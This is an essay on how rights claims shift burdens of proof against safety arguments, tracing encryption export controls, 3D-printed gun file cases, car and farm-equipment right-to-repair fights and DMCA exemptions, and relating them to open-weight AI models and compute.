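# Right to Repair, Right to Compute and Open Weights: Rights Claims and AI Safety Arguments

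## Rights, burdens of proof and safety arguments

People who want access to a technology often claim it as a right, and people who want to restrict it often reply that access is dangerous. Americans have had this argument over encryption software, cars and tractors, and are now having it over computing power and the files that make up AI models. The right to repair is the claim that owners and independent shops may fix a product and that its maker must supply the parts, tools and manuals. The right to compute is the claim that government may not restrict owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes without a strong, narrow reason. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, and supporters of open weights want companies to stay free to release them.

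Suppose a fault in the emissions system shuts down a farmer's tractor during harvest. The farmer may be able to replace the broken part, but the tractor will not run until someone restarts it with the right software. AgWeb, in *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers*, lists that restart among the jobs that Deere must let farmers and independent mechanics do under a July 2026 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency. iFixit, a company that campaigns for repair, writes in *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair. Can We Trust Them?* that one farmer reported losing $30,000 to $60,000 while waiting for a dealer to enter a code. The figure is the farmer's own, but it helps explain why farmers were angry.

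Suppose a software developer wants to download an AI model and run it at home. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run or change the model without asking its maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that nobody can recall weights after their release. The developer also needs compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, usually measured in operations or chips. The company that trained the model might refuse to release the weights, or it might be willing to release them but a government might forbid it.

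### What calling something a right does

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of what changes when somebody calls an interest a right. In a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, he argued that to justify stopping motorists from driving up Lexington Avenue, New York City officials only have to believe, on sound evidence, that the many gain more than the few lose. But if people have a right to do something, in Dworkin's strong sense, whoever wants to stop them needs special grounds, even when stopping them would leave the community somewhat better off. Dworkin later compared such rights to trump cards.

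A right shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to restrict it and limits the reasons they may use. Dworkin allowed that government may override a right to protect the rights of other people or to prevent a catastrophe. A clear and major public benefit might also be enough, though Dworkin thought that a right that gives way to mere benefit is not among the most important ones. The rights of other people count only if each person could demand the protection individually, even without majority support. A pedestrian's claim not to be run over by a tractor with disabled brakes easily passes this test, but a hope for slightly better national accident figures does not.

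Dworkin also demanded that an emergency be genuine, and complained of officials who ignore the difference between "what may happen and what will happen". He was responding to the claim that tolerating civil disobedience would end in anarchy. The demand is harder to apply to AI, where the arguments often concern severe harms with little or no track record. Anyone who had to show what *will* happen before restricting AI might have to wait for the disaster. But Dworkin also took from the judge Learned Hand the rule that we should discount the gravity of an evil by its likelihood, and under that rule a grave enough evil can weigh heavily even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, for example, comes to a thousand expected deaths. The rule excludes appeals to a frightening outcome with no estimate of its likelihood.

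For Dworkin, repairing a tractor or owning a rack of chips would be a fundamental right only if it protected a person's dignity, equal standing, or something of similar importance. Many legal rights don't. He had a legal right to drive in either direction on Fifty-seventh Street, for example, but the city would have done no wrong by making the street one-way. Repairing one's own tractor seems closer to that right than to free speech. Claimants have a stronger case if they can tie the new right to an older one, such as speech or property.

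Many lawyers also reject altogether the idea that rights are trumps. Möller, in *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, describes the dominant view as one on which rights must be balanced against competing interests, and tries to reconcile it with Dworkin's. Both views require whoever restricts a right to justify the restriction, but they differ on how strong the justification must be.

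### Who owes what to whom

A claimed right is hard to assess until we know who has the matching duty. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that people call rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* has the standard definitions. You have a *claim* when somebody else owes you a duty, a *privilege* to do something when you have no duty to refrain from it, and an *immunity* when somebody else lacks the power to change your legal position.

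The right to repair is mostly a claim against a private company. FTC Chairman Ferguson (2026) explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Deere must give farmers and independent shops the same repair resources it gives its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms" that take account of what farmers can afford. Deere has a duty to act, which the government enforces. In a footnote to *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin described such rights as rights against fellow citizens, giving the right to damages for a broken contract as an example.

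The right to compute, which Montana wrote into law in 2025, restricts government instead. Officials may not take away your chips, or stop you from using them, without meeting a demanding standard, but nobody is obliged to sell you any. The right is also limited. In the Stanford entry's example of property, other people have a duty to leave your computer alone, but you have no privilege to use it as a weapon or to break into someone else's machine. The claim therefore covers only "lawful purposes", which leaves open how early government may step in, before anybody has done anything unlawful.

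Philosophers call a claim to be *supplied* with a technology a positive right, meaning a right to receive some good or service. Dworkin's example was a right to minimum housing, held against the state. Here, examples would be a demand that a company publish its weights, or that a public body provide researchers with compute. The right to repair also involves supply, but unlike someone who asks a company to publish its weights, the owner has already bought the machine from the maker and is asking for what it takes to keep it working.

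The developer's two obstacles therefore need separate treatment. A right to compute limits government, so it is what the developer needs if the company wants to publish its weights and the government forbids it. It doesn't help if the company prefers to keep its weights private. The developer then needs a right to be supplied with them, which is much harder to defend.

### Danger to whom

On its Canadian website, John Deere warns that changes to a machine's code might disable its safety controls and "put people at risk". The company also mentions emissions and data security. It does not say whether the people at risk are the farmer who changed the software, a hired hand who later drives the tractor, or a stranger on the road. Safety arguments for restricting a technology fall into three kinds: those about harm to the user, to third parties, and to everyone who depends on a shared system.

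The main argument for letting users take risks with their own devices is that they consent to them. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." On this view, people may do anything they like to themselves, or let others do it to them, unless they have an obligation to some third party. Nozick acknowledged that John Locke disagreed, since Locke thought nobody could permit certain things, such as being killed. Consent also means little unless it is informed, and an owner without a manual may not know which repair is dangerous. That is a reason to provide warnings and better manuals, but a weak reason to keep the manual secret.

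A user's consent to a risk does not cover third parties, who have not agreed to it and often could not be asked. Nozick considered cases where we know that an act will hurt someone but cannot find out whom. A badly repaired brake poses this kind of risk, and so, on a far larger scale, does the danger that most worries AI developers. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses the threshold for high biological risk from OpenAI's safety framework, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

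Attacks on shared systems are a special case of harm to others, and they deserve separate treatment because a single weakness can affect so many people. Power grids and hospital networks are the usual examples of critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their failure would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. Suppose one password opened every tractor of a given model. An owner who learned it to fix one tractor could also get into their neighbors' tractors of that model. Even an owner who accepted every risk to their own machine, and suffered no harm, might still have given others the means of an attack.

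Nozick considered a simple rule for how much risk people may impose on others without their consent. Under this rule, an act violates someone's rights if the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed value. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 million loss, for example, comes to $100. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates a right. If the fixed value is a penny, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of the same loss reaches it, so the rule would forbid driving and much else. Nozick acknowledged that he had found no principled place to set the value.

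Instead of banning risky activities, the law could allow them and make people pay compensation when they cause harm. Nozick objected that some people cannot pay and that nobody can compensate the dead. Yet a ban also restricts many people who would never have hurt anyone, such as an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Nozick tentatively suggested that those who gain safety from a ban may owe something to the people it disadvantages, though certainly not to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. These arguments show that "there is some risk" is not enough to justify a restriction and that "nobody has been hurt yet" is not enough to rule one out, but they don't settle how to treat tractor software or model weights.

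### Marginal risk

Safety arguments also depend on what the risk is compared with. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a thief can already steal a tractor with a crowbar, a repair tool that also makes theft possible adds less danger than it seems to. Using marginal risk helps people who claim a right, because anyone who wants a restriction must show that the technology adds risk, not merely that it can cause harm.

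Wallace and colleagues studied gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. They gave extra weight to what they called differential harm, the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They compared gpt-oss with existing closed models and with open ones such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The choice of comparison matters because the company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, so a closed model may be much less useful to a criminal than an equally capable open one.

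Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in marginal risk can add up, which is a weakness of the measure. If each of ten releases adds 5 percent to the risk that existed before it, the total rises by about 63 percent, though each release looks nearly harmless compared with the one before it. Nozick had noticed the same pattern in ordinary life, where many acts may each carry too little danger to worry anyone but be very dangerous together. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to decide which to allow, and a theory of individual rights offers little help with that.

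### How courts set the burden

When someone challenges a law as unconstitutional, American judges generally apply one of three tests. The choice of test determines how good the government's reasons for the law must be and, as Snider explains in *Challenging Laws*, which side has the burden of proof.

Under rational-basis review, judges uphold a law if they can conceive of any reasonable set of facts that would justify it, so the government nearly always wins. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must have an important interest and must not burden the right much more than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, it must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. The Montana Legislature's 2024 briefing paper *Standard of Review* places the burden of proof under strict scrutiny on the state.

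If a state required a license to own more than a certain number of AI chips, its burden in court would depend on the standard of review. Under rational-basis review, the law would survive if a legislator could reasonably suppose that licenses help the police trace misuse, even with no evidence that they do. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that the license is a reasonably close fit to a serious problem. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to prove that a less restrictive measure, such as making sellers report large purchases, would fail.

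The test a court applies can affect whether it upholds a law. Three courts applied three different tests to a 2023 Texas law requiring certain pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The district court used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court used rational-basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, holding that Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, but she thought the law might well pass that test too.

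These tests apply to government, not to a manufacturer that refuses to sell a diagnostic tool. If the manufacturer sues to overturn a repair law, it will usually get only rational-basis review unless it can point to a fundamental right such as free speech. Lenient review therefore tends to help repair campaigners, while people who want to own chips or publish weights need stricter review.

The level of scrutiny a court applies depends partly on whether judges think a law regulates speech or conduct. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, noted that courts have been less consistent about laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Soon after the Supreme Court's Texas decision, one federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny to such a law, and on the same day another applied rational-basis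 review to a different one.

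## Encryption, gun files and the claim that code is speech, 1991 to 2026

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, or scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

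The State Department listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a license. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit quoted a department official who said the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide information that the United States needed. Nearly all of this harm would fall on third parties.

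In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which had looser rules for most software. Those rules exempted programs that were already public or available abroad, but Commerce did not extend the exemptions to encryption. An exporter therefore could not avoid the license requirement by arguing that the export added no risk. Commerce also counted posting a program on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. It did not restrict printed books, so an exporter needed a license to send encryption code abroad on a floppy disk but not on paper.

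### Three courts decide whether code is speech

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short output that nobody can reverse. The government restricted the export of encryption but not of hash functions, and Bernstein designed Snuffle partly to show that anyone could turn a hash function into encryption. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his academic paper, his source code and instructions in English. The department said he needed one for all three, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

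In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. The licensing requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that made Bernstein get official permission before he could speak. American courts accept such a system only if it tightly limits the discretion of the officials who run it. These officials could refuse any export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

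The government replied that it cared only about what the code did, not about the ideas in it. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could remove the protection of speech. She remarked that on the government's theory, when the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest, it should have asked whether the fire kept him warm. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, which is one of the few grounds for stopping a publication in advance.

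Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that professors sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but said most people want it to keep their messages secret, and he compared the code to a tool for building a machine. Fletcher kept her ruling narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive and giving no opinion on object code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules first.

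Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, won a broader ruling in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a license to export the same chapter electronically. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. They said courts should consider the code's function only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it.

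The Sixth Circuit said courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at that step. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would actually reduce them. The judges accepted that national security could justify limits on code, but found the evidence so far inconclusive. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules, so the old controls never had to meet that standard.

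In the next case, a court did apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on code, and the restriction survived. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on movie DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing tools that break copyright locks. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York reasoned that a programmer's commands to a computer are not speech, but that code shared with another programmer is, even as object code, because the other programmer can learn something from it. The court still upheld the ban on Corley's program because the law targeted only its ability to unlock a DVD.

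Campaigners often sum up these cases as "code is speech". That is roughly right about source code, but it doesn't determine who wins. Once a court accepts that the code is speech, it applies intermediate scrutiny, which the government can pass if it targets what the code does and has evidence of harm.

### Why the export rules gave way

The government had hoped to let encryption spread without losing the ability to read encrypted data. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1996), it gave industry two years to move toward key recovery, a system in which someone other than the user can produce the key, for instance when police have a court order. During that time, companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. Few customers wanted a product that gave someone else access to their key. In 1998 Vice President Al Gore relaxed the rules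 and promised another review within a year.

Export controls loosened substantially in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let American companies export any encryption product to individuals and businesses abroad, and retail products to foreign governments. Some controls remained, including reporting requirements and bans on exports to countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

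The courts deserve some of the credit. A lawyer predicted in FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) that the Bernstein ruling, if it survived, would force the government to rethink its whole policy. The ruling still stood when the White House announced its new policy that September, four months later. But the ruling concerned source code, and the Ninth Circuit assumed that the government would keep controlling object code and hardware even if it could no longer license source code. The 2000 rule also freed object code and hardware, which are what most customers buy.

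Commercial pressure explains that part better. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors who did not need a license. IBM, Microsoft, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup were among those that sent comments on the 2000 rule to the Bureau of Export Administration, and officials had shown drafts to industry groups before publishing it. Later in 2000 the government loosened the rules again for the European Union and eight other countries.

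The export controls had also stopped working. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP's source code, which its makers had legally exported as books, and rebuilt the program from them. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a message protected by a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Keys of that length were about the strongest that most exporters could sell without special permission, so the government was limiting most American exporters to encryption that a small nonprofit could break. It would probably have had to relax the controls even if Bernstein had never sued, though perhaps not so soon.

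### Which of the feared harms came about

Criminals adopted encryption, as officials had predicted. Thousands used EncroChat, a service that sold encrypted phones, until French and Dutch police broke into it in 2020. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests from the operation by June 2023. The case supports both sides of the encryption debate, since encryption hid a great deal of serious crime, but the police eventually gained access without a law that weakened everyone's phones.

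American law enforcement says that such successes are too rare and too expensive to rely on. In a 2014 speech called *Going Dark*, FBI Director James Comey complained that investigators often had a court order to read messages but no technical means to do it. The size of the problem is hard to establish. The FBI said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly. The Washington Post put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000. The federal courts began collecting figures on encryption in criminal wiretaps in 2001. In 2012 they reported four cases in which investigators could not break it, the first since the count began.

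Those figures leave out foreign intelligence, the State Department's main worry in the 1990s. Intelligence agencies do not disclose which messages they failed to read, so outsiders cannot tell how much the country lost.

Security researchers mostly think the restrictions were the greater danger. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and colleagues argued that any system guaranteeing police access would be more complicated and therefore easier to attack, and that thieves and foreign spies would target the stored keys. Abelson had given evidence for Bernstein in the 1990s.

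To sell abroad under the old export rules, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and much of it was still there long after the rules changed. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker could trick a browser and a website into falling back on this weak encryption and then read the traffic. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The government had defended the restriction as a security measure, but it was still making Americans less secure 15 years after its repeal.

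### The gun files

The State Department used its munitions rules against computer files again in 2013. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The single-shot gun had no serial number, so police could not trace it. According to the Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep’t of State*, the government considered posting the files an export of arms information because foreigners could download them. The company took the files down and sued.

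In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused to suspend the rules while the lawsuit went on. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech, so Popular Science's headline, *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*, overstated the decision. They weighed the company's temporary loss of some rights if they wrongly kept the files offline against the risk that national security "might be permanently harmed" if they wrongly allowed publication. A court that reasons this way will usually side with the government when a release is irreversible, even if the evidence of danger is weak.

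The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its gun files. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop supplying the state's residents. The legislature also made it a crime to give digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued again, and judges in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about which state should hear the case.

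In February 2026 the Third Circuit at least partly answered the speech question in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that only some code is, and that anyone who wants First Amendment protection must first show that the code, as people actually use it, communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because music is always expressive, whereas code can perform a task without communicating anything. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank might be a very good way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make it speech.

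Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers whether the code is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it expresses. Defense Distributed had listed its file types and called them "mere information stores", but had not explained which of them could drive a printer or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge offered it a chance to add those details, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files are speech. Courts may one day apply the same test to model weights.

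Both sides have exaggerated in describing the result. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) treats it as a clear win for gun control, though a company with a better-drafted complaint might still succeed. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames legal technicalities, but the ruling also changed who has to produce evidence first. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a programmer who shares source code is protected from the start and the government must prove that the danger is real, whereas in the Third Circuit the programmer has the first burden of proof.

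Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) centers on that difference and asks the Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's approach. It also asks the justices to decide whether the case belonged in Texas all along, so they could take it without ruling on the question about code. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first chose not to respond, the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. At the start of December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

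## Car repair, copyright locks and the safety agencies, 2001 to 2024

While courts were deciding whether programmers could publish code, mechanics were struggling with the software in cars. CollisionWeek's *Senate Introduces Right to Repair Act Companion Bill* (2002) explained that the Clean Air Act required cars built after 1994 to carry a computer that monitors emissions. Carmakers had to share repair information with independent shops, but only for the emissions system. Computers soon ran the brakes, steering and ignition too. At a U.S. House hearing in the mid-2000s, lawmakers heard that most newer vehicles had at least 15 computers.

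### The first repair campaigns

In 2001 Representatives Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, and Edolphus Towns, a New York Democrat, introduced the Motor Vehicle Owners' Right to Repair Act. It would have made carmakers share the information that owners and independent shops needed to diagnose and fix cars. Senator Paul Wellstone introduced a companion bill the next year.

Supporters and critics of the bill both cited safety. Bill Haas of the Automotive Service Association, a trade group for repair shops, testified in 2002 that independent mechanics could not fix anti-lock brakes, airbags or stability control without data from the vehicle, Arab News' *US auto exports hurt small repairshops* reported. FenderBender's *Manufacturers and Independent Repairers Question Solution to the Proposed Right to Repair* quoted Consumer Reports as warning that the bill could weaken antitheft systems and let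 unscrupulous mechanics retune engines for more power and more pollution, and as saying that the industry had already solved the problem.

Carmakers preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. In a September 2002 letter to the Senate subcommittee considering the bill, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers (2002) and another industry group committed their members to giving independent shops service information and diagnostic tools. The Automotive Service Association was satisfied with that deal, but parts retailers such as AutoZone and NAPA kept campaigning for the bill, which Congress never passed.

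The campaigners had more success in Massachusetts. In 2012 the legislature passed a compromise with the carmakers, but it was too late to take a separate repair measure off the November ballot, and voters approved that measure overwhelmingly. Lawmakers merged the two laws in late 2013.

Neither carmakers nor parts companies wanted to repeat the fight in every state, so in January 2014 their *Memorandum of Understanding* (AAIA, CARE, Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers, 2014) extended the main terms of the Massachusetts law nationwide. For cars from model year 2002 onward, carmakers agreed to sell owners and independent shops the same repair information and tools that dealers get, on "fair and reasonable terms". From model year 2018, a mechanic would be able to use an ordinary computer and a standard connector instead of a different tool for each brand.

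The agreement dealt with theft separately. Carmakers could withhold the information needed to reset an immobilizer, the device that stops a car from starting without the right code, but mechanics could still get it through a system for vetted professionals. This safety exception covered only information that could help thieves, so carmakers did not have to keep brake manuals secret to protect antitheft codes.

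Enforcement was the agreement's weak point. A shop could complain to a panel with two members from each side and a neutral chair, but the parts industry's own *Frequently Asked Questions About the Right to Repair National Memorandum Of Understanding* (2014) states that the agreement had no legal force outside Massachusetts. In Hohfeld's terms, shops elsewhere had no claim, because carmakers owed them no legal duty. In return for the carmakers' promise, the two parts groups agreed to oppose new state repair laws through 2018.

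The agreement also left out most data that cars send wirelessly, which became the subject of a 2020 ballot measure in Massachusetts. In 2023 carmakers signed a new agreement with the Automotive Service Association and a group of collision repairers. The Auto Care Association, formerly AAIA, said nobody had consulted it and it did not support the deal, according to CollisionWeek (2023).

### A copyright law that covers cars

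Copyright law was another obstacle for owners who had the skill to fix their own car's software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that film studios used against Eric Corley, prohibits breaking a software lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The program that runs an engine is such a work, so an owner who broke the lock to repair the engine could violate Section 1201 without infringing anyone's copyright.

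Congress allowed the Librarian of Congress to exempt particular kinds of works from the ban on circumvention every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015) explains that applicants must prove that their intended use probably does not infringe copyright and that the ban is hindering it or soon will. The Librarian then weighs five factors. Four concern matters such as the availability and market value of copyrighted works, and the fifth is "such other factors as the Librarian considers appropriate".

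The exemption process puts the burden of proof on the person who wants access, whereas a rights claim would put it on whoever wants to restrict access. As of 2015, applicants also had to prove their case again in every round, even to keep an exemption they had already won.

### The 2015 proceeding

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked for an exemption that would let owners, or people acting for them, break copyright locks to diagnose, repair or modify their vehicles. A law clinic at the University of Southern California asked for the same for farm machinery. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015) describes the evidence. If a mechanic fits gears of a different size, for example, someone has to update the car's computer or the speedometer will be wrong. One witness described a broken power window that the manufacturer's diagnostic tool showed as working. The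 witness and a colleague found the fault by taking the software apart.

General Motors, John Deere and the carmakers' associations opposed the exemption. They relied mainly on the fifth factor, arguing that owners would make cars less safe, dirtier and easier to hack, and that people buying used cars would not know what earlier owners had changed. The National Network to End Domestic Violence warned that abusers might use the access to stalk their victims. The opponents conceded that the harms were hard to quantify and that many modifications would cause no harm. They also argued that the 2014 agreement made an exemption unnecessary, but the agreement did not cover cars made before model year 2002 or any tractors.

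In May 2015 the Office wrote to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation to ask for their views. The EPA urged it to refuse the exemption. Most of the engine software changes the agency had seen in its enforcement work were meant to increase power or save fuel, and these often increased pollution. That is weak evidence about owners in general, because an enforcement agency mostly sees people it suspects of breaking the law. The EPA also said that, although tampering with emissions controls was already illegal, it could stop the people selling tampering products more effectively if breaking the locks was illegal too.

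The Department of Transportation identified a gap in the law. The federal ban on disabling a car's safety equipment applied to manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses but not to owners, and many functions critical to safety had no specific federal standard. An owner who altered the brake software could endanger passengers in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists without breaking federal safety law.

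NTIA (2015) supported the exemption and said that treating security measures installed for other reasons as copyright protection was a "fundamental misuse" of Section 1201. It argued that other agencies had their own laws for dealing with pollution and road safety, and that after several rounds of exemptions there was no evidence that any of them had caused harm outside copyright.

Register Maria Pallante found that the software locks substantially hindered lawful repair and that the claimed damage to the vehicle market was speculative, but she thought it would be wrong to ignore the other agencies. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in October 2015. Owners could break locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles, including tractors, but not to get into entertainment systems or wireless services. Anyone who broke another law in the process, including emissions rules,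 lost the exemption. Owners also had to wait for the first twelve months of the exemption's three-year term before using it, so that other agencies could prepare.

The Librarian refused to let repair shops break locks on an owner's behalf because the Copyright Office believed that only Congress could allow it. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools and services for breaking locks, and the Librarian cannot make exceptions to that ban. This was backwards for road safety, because the exemption covered only owners, while the federal ban on disabling safety equipment applied to repair businesses and not to owners.

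### Volkswagen

On September 18, 2015, nine days after the Department of Transportation sent its letter, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Kravets reported in *Should research on vehicle software be hidden from the public?* that as many as 11 million diesel vehicles contained software that could recognize a test and turn the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving they emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen belonged to the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, which had told the Copyright Office that giving owners access to the software would create or worsen "serious threats to safety and security".

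EFF argued that Section 1201 had shielded Volkswagen's code from outside investigators, but the way the fraud was discovered only partly supports this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the exhaust of diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads, which did not require breaking a software lock. After they published their results in 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator questioned the company for more than a year before it admitted that software was responsible. Access to the code might have shortened their investigation.

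The scandal did more damage to the assumption that cars with locked software are clean. The agencies had been comparing cars altered by their owners with cars that worked as their makers promised. An estimate of the marginal risk of opening up the software should also include the harm manufacturers can do, on a much larger scale, when outsiders cannot inspect it.

The EPA was nevertheless right to worry about tampering. In 2020 its enforcement staff estimated that people had removed or disabled the emissions controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. Section 1201 had not prevented this, even though it banned breaking the trucks' software locks for any purpose during most of that time and the 2015 exemption never covered illegal tampering.

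### Medical devices and the later exemptions

In 2015, a group of patients and researchers had also asked for access to the software in devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, expressed significant reservations. The Librarian allowed security researchers to examine implantable devices only if nobody would use those devices for patient care. Patients could read data from their own devices, but only by picking up signals the devices were already transmitting.

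In 2018 carmakers again opposed letting repair shops rely on the vehicle exemption. The Auto Alliance argued that the 2014 agreement already gave shops the tools they needed and that the law did not allow such an exemption. The Librarian of Congress removed the words that limited the exemption to owners, but did not assure shops that they could legally charge for the work under the separate ban on lock-breaking services. The 2018 rule also let people break locks to repair smartphones and home appliances.

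By 2021 companies that service hospital equipment wanted an exemption for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers said this would endanger patients and expose hospitals to cyberattacks. The FDA, which had published a report on independent servicing in 2018, did not support the manufacturers. It told the Copyright Office that an exemption limited to diagnosis, maintenance and repair would not necessarily make devices materially less safe from cyberattack. In 2015 the FDA had considered patients' access to devices such as pacemakers, but the question was now about trained technicians repairing equipment such as scanners. The Librarian granted the exemption without a delay.

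The Librarian also changed how the vehicle exemption dealt with other laws. Under the 2015 version, an owner who violated emissions rules lost the exemption and so might also have broken copyright law. The 2021 version only warned that the exemption is no defense under other laws, which was similar to what NTIA had suggested six years earlier. This approach leaves pollution to environmental regulators rather than copyright law.

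In 2024 the Librarian renewed the vehicle and medical exemptions. New exemptions covered commercial kitchen equipment, such as restaurant ice cream machines, and let vehicle owners access the operating data their vehicles produce, including data sent wirelessly.

### Who should decide

In 2015 Pallante wrote that many of the issues before her "would be more properly debated by Congress" or by specialist agencies. Her staff were copyright experts who could not set a standard for brake software, inspect a garage or order a recall. They could only recommend an exemption from a ban that applied equally to an owner fixing a speedometer and one disabling a pollution filter. Manufacturers benefited from having these issues argued before copyright officials, since refusing an exemption kept their locks in place even if nobody had shown that the locks made cars safer.

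On the other hand, NTIA's confidence that the right agencies would deal with the risks assumed that those agencies had the necessary powers, and the Department of Transportation did not have them over vehicle owners. If a copyright rule happens to be the only thing preventing a dangerous act, officials who remove it without warning could cause real harm, even if that harm is outside their field. It was therefore sensible to consult the specialist agencies and give them some notice.

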